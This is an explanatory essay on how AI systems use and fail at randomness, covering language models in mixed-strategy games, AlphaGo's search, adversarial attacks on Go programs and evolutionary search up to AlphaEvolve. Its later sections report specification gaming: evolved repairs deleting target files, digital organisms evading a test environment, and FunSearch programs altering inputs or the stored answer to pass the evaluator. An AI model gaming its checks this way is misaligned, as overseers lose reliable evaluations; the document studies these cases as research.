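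A model that can see its earlier choices does better on average because it can correct for them, but these corrections create new patterns. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one experiment, each model chose between two letters ten times in a row. It could see its previous choices and was instructed to pick each letter with probability 1/2.

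Five of the six models chose the two letters almost equally often, but they did it by switching letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who knew the last choice could usually guess the next. A fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coins would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48.

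### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions. The second stage appears to make models much worse at choosing randomly. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five simple distributions. The average share of misplaced probability rose from 19% to 34% for Llama, from 20% to 45% for Mistral and from 20% to 54% for Qwen.

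OLMo-2's developers have published every stage of that model family's training, and the error rose from 24% at the first stage to 32%, 41% and then 44%. More training alone did not have this effect. A Qwen model trained on a large amount of extra text, mostly code, but without instruction tuning, did about as well as its base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of instruction tuning, can't be the whole explanation either, because Mistral's developers describe a process without it.

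All these figures come from counting sampled answers, so they contain some noise. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities directly. A model may write 17 as one token or two, with or without a space in front, so Ansari added up the probabilities of the usual ways of writing each number. A model that writes 1 may also continue to 17, so the calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number. This method shows how much of the bias lies in the model's own probabilities, before settings such as temperature change them.

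Instruction tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs of models. The most extreme case was a small Gemma model choosing a number from 1 to 30. Making the choice even would have required moving about 14% of the base version's probability to other numbers, compared with 97% for the tuned version, which is practically the maximum. When Ansari supplied the opening "Answer:", the tuned model almost always chose 17.

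Tuned models' choices resemble people's in some ways. When psychologists asked 1,770 people for a number from 0 to 9, 7 was the most common answer, given by 28%. Most tuned models also chose 7 most often in the range 1 to 10. Both people and tuned models tend to avoid the ends of a range. But tuned models also almost never choose multiples of 10. Base models do not avoid them, and the psychologists do not describe this habit in people. Ansari tested only models with public weights, many of them small, so the exact preferences may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

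### Random numbers from outside, and from the model itself

Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a draw from a given distribution. The model then only has to convert the number into a draw, for instance by dividing the interval into seven equal parts, one for each of seven colours. Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more passed the tests for both uniform and normal distributions.

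Letting the model write code to draw the number was less reliable. Gemini's code usually didn't set a seed, and the software that ran it seems to have used the same seed each time, so the results repeated.

Foster gave his six models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and asked them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%. Without the tool, the reasoning models picked the more likely letter almost every time. With it, all six matched the stated probabilities about as closely as truly random choices would.

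Some researchers want models to choose unpredictably without such a tool. Misaki and Akiba's method, String Seed of Thought, prompts the model to write a random-looking string of characters and then use it to make the choice, for example by adding up character codes and taking a remainder. This helps because a long string involves many small choices whose uncertainty accumulates, whereas a single choice between "heads" and "tails" may be almost certain. The method works well on simple choices with models that can reason step by step.

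Its weak point is that the strings are not very random either. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that one Qwen model kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". They asked six other models for strings drawn from 95 characters, and all six favoured some characters over others. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 characters in 1,000 strings.

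Their remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each, and compare them character by character. The model writes 1 if the character in the first string has the higher code, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the shuffled strings are "K7m" and "p2Q", K has a lower code than p, 7 has a higher code than 2, and m has a higher code than Q, which gives 011. Read as binary, 011 is 3, and dividing by the eight possible values gives 0.375. The model can then use this number as if it had come from a random-number tool. Strings of 16 characters give 65,536 possible values.

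A bias toward certain characters largely cancels out because it affects both strings equally. If the strings are independent, the first character is as likely to rank above the second as below it. Only ties skew the result, because they count as 0. If the two characters match 4% of the time, a 1 comes up 48% of the time instead of 50%.

Guo and colleagues compared this method with direct requests and with the single string, using five models and five distributions. This method came closest to the target distribution in 24 of the 25 combinations. However, the model writes both strings in the same answer, so the second can depend on the first. A good match over many answers also does not show that an opponent with access to the same model could not predict them.

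### Choosing the probabilities

A player who can carry out any mixed strategy still has to find the right one. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, wants to match and the other, Column, wants to mismatch. One of Row's prizes is larger than the rest. In the most lopsided version with the smallest stakes, the prizes are as follows, with Row's first:

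| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes Top look attractive. As in the bluffing example, Row's probabilities have to leave Column indifferent, and Column's prizes are the same for matching in either place. Column must adjust to the $80 prize by playing Left only one time in eight.

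Foster described the game in neutral terms, without mentioning randomisation, and varied the letters and their order. When the models reasoned before answering but had no tool, each of the six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of its replies to this version. In an earlier experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, 96% of human players chose Top.

Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma stated that the equilibrium was a coin flip, wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

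Playing Top every time is the better choice against anyone who plays Left more than one time in eight, but it becomes a mistake when Column expects it. GPT-6 Luna, as Column, played Left in 23% of its replies.

Next, Foster offered the random-number tool without requiring the models to use it. Here are the average errors, in percentage points, for both tasks:

| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Matching pennies, with tool |
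|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

The tool almost eliminated errors in carrying out stated probabilities, but only Haiku came close to equilibrium in the game. Even perfect play would have shown an error of 1 to 2 points in the game because of chance.

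Some models used the tool less often when it mattered most. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of its decisions when Row's largest prize was twice the basic one, but in only 7% when it was four or eight times the basic one. Gemini 3.8 Flash drew one every time in the least lopsided version and 38% of the time in the most lopsided. Nemotron usually drew a number, but its choices as Column remained far from equilibrium.

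### What an informed opponent gains

Gu and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could gain when a model fails to carry out a known strategy. They asked three Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, and told them to choose each server with equal probability. An attacker who knows a patrol's habits will attack the server it inspects least. If the patrol inspects all four equally, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, which is the lowest rate any patrol plan can achieve. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models inspected at least one server so rarely that an informed attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

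In Foster's game, a Column player who knows that Row always plays Top can play Right every time and collect $20, instead of the $15 average that Row's equilibrium strategy allows. To estimate how much an opponent could gain when the models had the random-number tool, Foster split each set of replies in half, using one half to find the opponent's best fixed action and the other to measure what it would earn. Averaged over both roles and all versions of the game, the opponent earned between 4% and 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

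These results were calculated from recorded choices, without a live opponent who learned and adapted. However, Foster points out that many people may delegate decisions to the same model. An opponent who has studied one copy may be able to exploit the others if their prompts are similar. When the right probabilities are known, he suggests giving the model those probabilities and a random-number tool.

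## AlphaGo: tree search and two improbable moves

Pluribus randomises because poker players hide their cards. In Go both players see the whole board, so a player who knew the best move in every position could play it every time without revealing any hidden information. Go programs instead use chance to estimate how good a position is when nobody can calculate the answer.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The paper introduced AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind.

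Chess programs also face too many sequences to check, but they can stop after some number of moves and add up the values of the pieces. A Go stone is worth little by itself, and its value depends on all the others.

### Judging a position by random games

IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes how Go programs got around this problem. From a given position, a program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, notes who won, and repeats. If it wins 73% of these random games after move A and 54% after move B, A looks better. Programmers call such a game a playout or rollout.

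Simple averaging over random playouts can overrate a losing move, however many playouts are run. Suppose a move wins against 199 of the opponent's 200 replies and loses to the last one. The move scores 99.5% because a random opponent picks the reply that beats it only once in 200 games on average, while a competent opponent picks it every time.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Bouzy and Helmstetter found in 2003 that playouts alone could produce fairly reasonable moves. The breakthrough came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which records the replies it has tried and runs more playouts on the stronger ones. MoGo and Crazy Stone were two of the first programs to use it. Another, Fuego, had only the basic rules built in, and in 2009 it beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start to beat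 a top professional.

### The four steps

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score under the rule below, then the opponent's reply with the highest score, and so on to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expand.** It adds a new position there. In the version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues describe, this happened after about 40 visits to a move. A neural network then gave each legal move from the new position a prior probability, which is an estimate made before any search.
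3. **Evaluate.** It estimates who will win from there, using a playout, a network or both.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the record of every move on the path. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the result changes sign at each level.

The selection score of a move is

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior probability, N is its number of visits, and T is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which shrinks when the program visits the move and slowly grows when it visits other moves.

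Take three moves with prior probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Suppose that every visit to A returns −0.1, every visit to B returns −0.3 and every visit to C returns +0.4. Let c be 1, and let an untried move have an average of 0. The first visit goes to A, which has the highest prior. The scores then develop like this:

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
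| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.14 | A |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.17 | A |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | C |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.51 | C |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.48 | C |

At the fifth visit, C's score is 0.1 × √4 / 1 = 0.2, all from the bonus. After that, C's good results keep the search choosing it until the 15th visit, when B's bonus has grown enough for the search to try B again.

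This rule involves no random draw, unlike Thompson sampling. Two searches with the same records select the same move.

### Where AlphaGo used chance

AlphaGo's prior probabilities came from a policy network that Silver and colleagues trained on about 30 million positions from games between people. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. The team also trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original guided the search better. The researchers presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

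To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates. One came from a second network, the value network, which predicted the winner directly. The other was the result of a playout, in which a much faster and cruder model played the game to its end, drawing each move at random according to its own probabilities. The playouts were still random but favoured plausible moves. In a tournament between versions of the program, the one that used both estimates won at least 95% of its games against the others.

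Chance also helped train the value network. When the researchers trained it on every position from complete human games, the network memorised the outcomes, and its error was 0.37 on new positions compared with 0.19 on familiar ones. They then generated 30 million games and took one position from each. In each game, the policy network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one completely random legal move, and the stronger copy finished the game. After training on these positions, the network's errors on new and familiar positions were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.226.

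DeepMind's next programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games and dropped the playouts, using only the network to evaluate positions. A program that learns only from its own games needs variety in them, or it will keep playing the moves it already rates highly. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the root, so that the search occasionally examines a move the network rates poorly. It also draws some moves at random, favoring those with more visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. If it draws in proportion to visits, a move with 400 visits has a 25% chance of being played. Later in the game, it plays the most-visited move.

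### How the program picks its move in a match

Match play uses neither the noise nor the random draw. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this for Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela samples its moves in training to vary the openings, but in deployment it plays the most-visited move and stops searching early once no other move can catch up in visits.

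AlphaGo also played the most-visited move, which was not always the move with the highest average result. IEEE Spectrum compares a move that won 7 of 10 playouts with one that won 65,000 of 100,000. The first has the higher average, but a move with an even chance of winning would do at least that well in 17% of 10-playout samples. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) gives an example in which a program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning although 95 others had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. AlphaGo searched for longer when its most-visited move and its highest-scoring move differed.

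Most of the randomness averages out with enough visits. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) repeated its measurements at different search depths using KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. KataGo's estimates of who would own each part of the board fluctuated slightly with 20 visits per position, but the overall pattern was stable from 20 visits to 200.

### Move 37

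AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes it as the apparent turning point and a move no human would play. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. A Google post reprinted by History of Information put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

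That number measures how unusual the move was among human players, not how good it was. In the selection rule, it affects only the bonus. AlphaGo used c = 5 against Fan Hui. Suppose an untried move starts 0.2 points behind the current favourite, and ignore the favourite's own small bonus. A move with a prior probability of 10% overcomes that gap after one visit to the position. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.0005 × √T, which reaches 0.2 only after 160,000 visits.

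This delays the move for a long time but does not rule it out. The multi-machine version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors, and each processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second from an empty board, so the root could collect this many visits within one turn. Once the search had tried the move, good results could raise its average, as they did for C in the example. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high average value to overcome such a low prior.

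Bailey also asks whether the program, as trained, was bound to play the move. Chance could have affected the result through the playouts or through AlphaGo's networks, which processed each position in one of eight rotations or reflections chosen at random. Only repeated searches from the same position would show how often AlphaGo chose move 37.

### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180. Google's estimate of the probability of Lee's move was also 1 in 10,000.

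In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum discussion, Uberdude inferred that few of AlphaGo's playouts could have included the wedge before Lee played it. The selection rule supports this. Every simulation passes through the root, but a position several moves ahead receives only a share of them. If such a position gets 10,000 visits, a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05. That bonus can't make up a gap of 0.2 in value, so the program never tries the reply. It then evaluates every earlier move on that path as if the opponent will not play the reply.

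AlphaGo continued searching during its opponent's turn. When the opponent moved, AlphaGo reused the part of the tree below that move. This saved work if the move was expected, but there was little to reuse if the search had hardly visited it.

But the low prior can't explain the whole failure, because it no longer mattered once Lee's stone was on the board. AlphaGo could spend its next turn searching for an answer, and it still chose a bad one. According to beSUCCESS, David Silver, who led the research, said after the game that it was hard to know where AlphaGo would have "holes in its knowledge" because it learned from self-play. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that his team cancelled its plans for the next day so it could look for a bug, but found none. An article hosted by O'Reilly reports that Aja Huang, another member of the team, said in June 2016 that they had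 repaired the weakness and that the program would now keep its lead after move 78. His account suggests that the networks had also misjudged the positions that followed the wedge.

The two moves were about equally improbable, but they placed different demands on AlphaGo's search. Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options at the root of the tree, so the search only had to visit it enough for an initial evaluation. To prepare for move 78, the search had to examine an opponent's unlikely reply before it was played, in a part of the tree that few simulations may have reached.

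Giving every reply an equal chance would have solved this only with far more computation. With 250 legal moves at each turn, there are 62,500 two-move sequences, and nearly all of an even search's visits would go to bad ones. The prior probabilities let AlphaGo look far ahead along likely lines, but they also made its search shallow along lines that human players rarely choose.

### Blind spots that more search does not remove

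Later Go programs became much stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents, but they can still lose to weak players. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its main method is to lead KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the ring. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that the attacking programs succeed more than 97% of the time, even though amateurs can easily beat them. A Go expert on Wang's team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

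The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. With AlphaGo's c of 5, that many visits would give a move at the root with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a bonus of about 1.6, enough to overcome most gaps in value. Positions further down the tree get fewer visits, but too little search probably doesn't explain the whole weakness. If the network wrongly judges the ring to be safe, the search averages the same error thousands of times.

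KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training, which made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by retraining the attacker against each new version. The retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

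In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known flaws of such programs. It also mentioned that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, patterns of repeated threats and escapes that beginners learn early.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions to two games, including Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and try not to take the last one. The standard method often failed to match perfect play. Adding another training signal improved the results considerably, especially in Chomp, which suggests that the network had been learning too little from wins and losses alone.

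Choosing at random among the top moves would make a Go program harder to predict, but this would not help much if the network misjudged all of them in the same way.

### Planners that use the method today

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero search in this way, and researchers have adapted the method to problems outside board games. *Unitary Synthesis with AlphaZero via Dynamic Circuits* (2025) uses it to build quantum circuits, with a network that guides the search and estimates the reward from each partial circuit. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* lists MuZero and AlphaDev among the program's successors.

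Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer can check a finished formal proof exactly, much as the rules of Go determine who won a finished game. But until the proof is complete, the search depends on estimates of which steps are promising, and it may take a long time to first try a step with a very low prior.

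## Evolved circuits and AlphaEvolve: random variation followed by selection

AlphaGo's search favours moves its network rates as likely. An evolutionary algorithm can start without such guidance. It makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, scores the results and builds the next set from those that scored best. Researchers have used the method for decades to design circuits, robots and simulated creatures. In newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the changes.

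### Two generations of a small example

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that evolution needs copying, variation and selection, whether in nature or in a computer. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates. In each round, or generation, it scores every candidate with its evaluator, called the fitness function. The best become parents, which the algorithm copies with random changes called mutations.

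Suppose the candidates are strings of six binary digits and the score is the number of 1s. The population has four members. In each generation the program keeps the two best and adds a copy of each with one randomly chosen digit flipped.

| Generation | Population, with scores |
|---|---|
| Start | 110100 (3), 011010 (3), 010010 (2), 000100 (1) |
| 1 | 110100 (3), 011010 (3), 110110 (4), 010010 (2) |
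| 2 | 110110 (4), 011010 (3), 111110 (5), 011011 (4) |

In the first generation, flipping the fifth digit of 110100 improved it, while flipping the third digit of 011010 made it worse. The program then kept 110110 and chose at random between the two strings that scored 3. Both mutations in the second generation helped. Many evolutionary algorithms also combine two parents, a step called crossover. Joining the first four digits of 111110 to the last two of 011011 would give a perfect 111111.

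Best-of-N draws every candidate from scratch, but an evolutionary algorithm can build on partial successes. Suppose a design needs two unlikely changes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any attempt. Getting both at once takes a million attempts on average. If the first change raises the score by itself, the algorithm can keep it while trying for the second, and getting both takes about 2,000 attempts. If the first change has no effect alone, selection doesn't favor the candidates that have it.

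### A circuit that depended on its own chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that he had evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can rewire (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He used a 10-by-10 corner of its cells, and a string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each cell did with signals from its neighbours and where it sent the results.

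The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought it could not be done without them. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish tones whose cycles last tens of thousands of times as long.

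Thompson started with 50 random strings. His computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. For the other 49 places, it drew parents at random, weighted so that the best string would average twice as many offspring as the median-ranked one. It applied crossover with a probability of 70%, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 digits per string.

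Thompson had to design the scoring rule as carefully as the search. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold between on and off, had failed. Averaging the voltage instead let the score reflect tiny improvements. He also calibrated the score so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output got zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects raised the scores of such circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

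The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying the input. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 circuits out of roughly 10^542 possible strings.

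To see how the final circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values one by one and undid any change that hurt performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A digital designer would normally ignore both, but every score in the experiment came from the physical chip, so these effects could influence which circuits survived.

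Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that had occurred during evolution. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. This is a milder dependence on temperature than Lehman and colleagues describe when they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

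Thompson also loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip. The previous best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To remedy this dependence, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would then score well only if it worked on all of them.

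### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell later built a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components through a grid of electronic switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but the only plug-in components on this board were ten transistors.

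A random arrangement of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had almost nothing to select from. Layzell therefore gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Above 60 cycles per second, a circuit also earned points for being close to the target frequency and for keeping a steady frequency over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds. The 60-cycle limit was meant to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 cycles per second.

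Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's copper tracks as an aerial. The signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had excluded mains hum, but the scoring rule still accepted these radio signals.

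Giving credit for noise made both the task and the radio possible. A rule that rewarded only stable oscillation over a long period would have excluded the radio, but according to the researchers, it would probably have produced no oscillator either. A stricter test at the end of each run could have separated oscillators from radios without removing the early credit for noise.

Even the genuine oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working without it.

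### Loopholes in simulations and tests

Lehman and colleagues collected such stories from digital evolution researchers and chose 32 of 90 submissions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from other branches of AI. Both groups picked surprising cases, so the collections show what can happen but not how often.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but the highest-scoring creatures were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

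GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files. One candidate deleted those files, and because of how the test handled missing files, every candidate then received a perfect score.

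Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster. After each mutation, his system measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

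Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so the inputs no longer revealed whether an organism was being tested. Copying speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, it stayed in the population and could benefit from the task there. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the population itself and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

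In a study of learning by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the best neural networks hardly used their senses. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever it had just been rewarded for. Shuffling the objects was enough to stop this. Ofria's organisms didn't need a pattern in the test, because they could survive with a single lucky pass.

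### Surprises that were real solutions

Researchers sometimes seek strange results. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they prepared a large collection of gaits in simulation. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides possible designs into categories and keeps the best one in each. They categorized gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so the algorithm could keep a slow gait if it was the fastest in its category.

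The team assumed that the category in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty. The algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which could be useful if a robot's feet were broken.

Random assembly also produced a discovery in physics. Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program he wrote in 2014 to design experiments with entangled photons, light particles whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated lasers, crystals and other laboratory parts at random and calculated the result. Whenever an arrangement produced an interesting kind of entanglement, the program added it to the list of available parts, so later experiments could use it as a single part.

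Krenn had given the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had found ten. In its arrangement, all the photons came from one crystal or all from the other, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about and which nobody had connected to this kind of entanglement. The extra dimension was a real result rather than a loophole in the simulation, because the simulated physics was correct.

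### FunSearch: a language model writes the mutations

Random changes work well on strings of digits but badly on computer code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running. A language model can propose changes that usually make sense, such as replacing a loop or trying a different formula. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combined such a model with an automatic evaluator.

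Its best-known test was the cap set problem, which is to find as many points as possible with no three on a line, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points count as a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions the answer is four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), but the problem becomes very hard as the number of dimensions grows.

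FunSearch evolved the sets indirectly. The language model wrote a function that gave every point a priority, a fixed program used those priorities to build a set, and the evaluator checked the set for lines. The researchers could read the winning functions, and they noticed that one treated positions four apart alike, which suggested a symmetry. When they limited the search to symmetric sets, FunSearch quickly found much larger ones. According to Dharna and colleagues, this led to the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the problem.

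Alex Novikov, a member of the team, also listed ways evolved programs had cheated. Some changed their input data or global variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical vectors that triggered special cases. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. Novikov thinks evolving code is particularly prone to such exploits because a running program has many ways to interfere with the test.

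### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, applies the same idea to a wider range of programs. The user describes the problem, supplies a starting program, which may be quite naive, and writes an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, describes the loop that follows:

1. The system samples earlier programs from a database, along with instructions from a pool of prompts.
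2. A language model reads them and writes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator compiles the new program, runs it and scores it.
4. The system adds the program to the database only if it is correct and ranks near the top.

If the database held only the few highest scorers, the programs would soon resemble one another and the search could get stuck. AlphaEvolve can therefore group programs by properties such as length, as MAP-Elites does. It can also divide them into islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately. Chance affects which programs and prompts the system picks and which tokens the language model generates.

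*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4 × 4 matrices if each is split into four 2 × 2 blocks. Using it once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

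The evolved program was a numerical search for multiplication methods, and the evaluator started it from several random points. The language model improved the search, which then found a method that uses 48 multiplications. Anyone can check this method exactly by multiplying out the formulas, so its score can't be due to a flaw in the evaluator.

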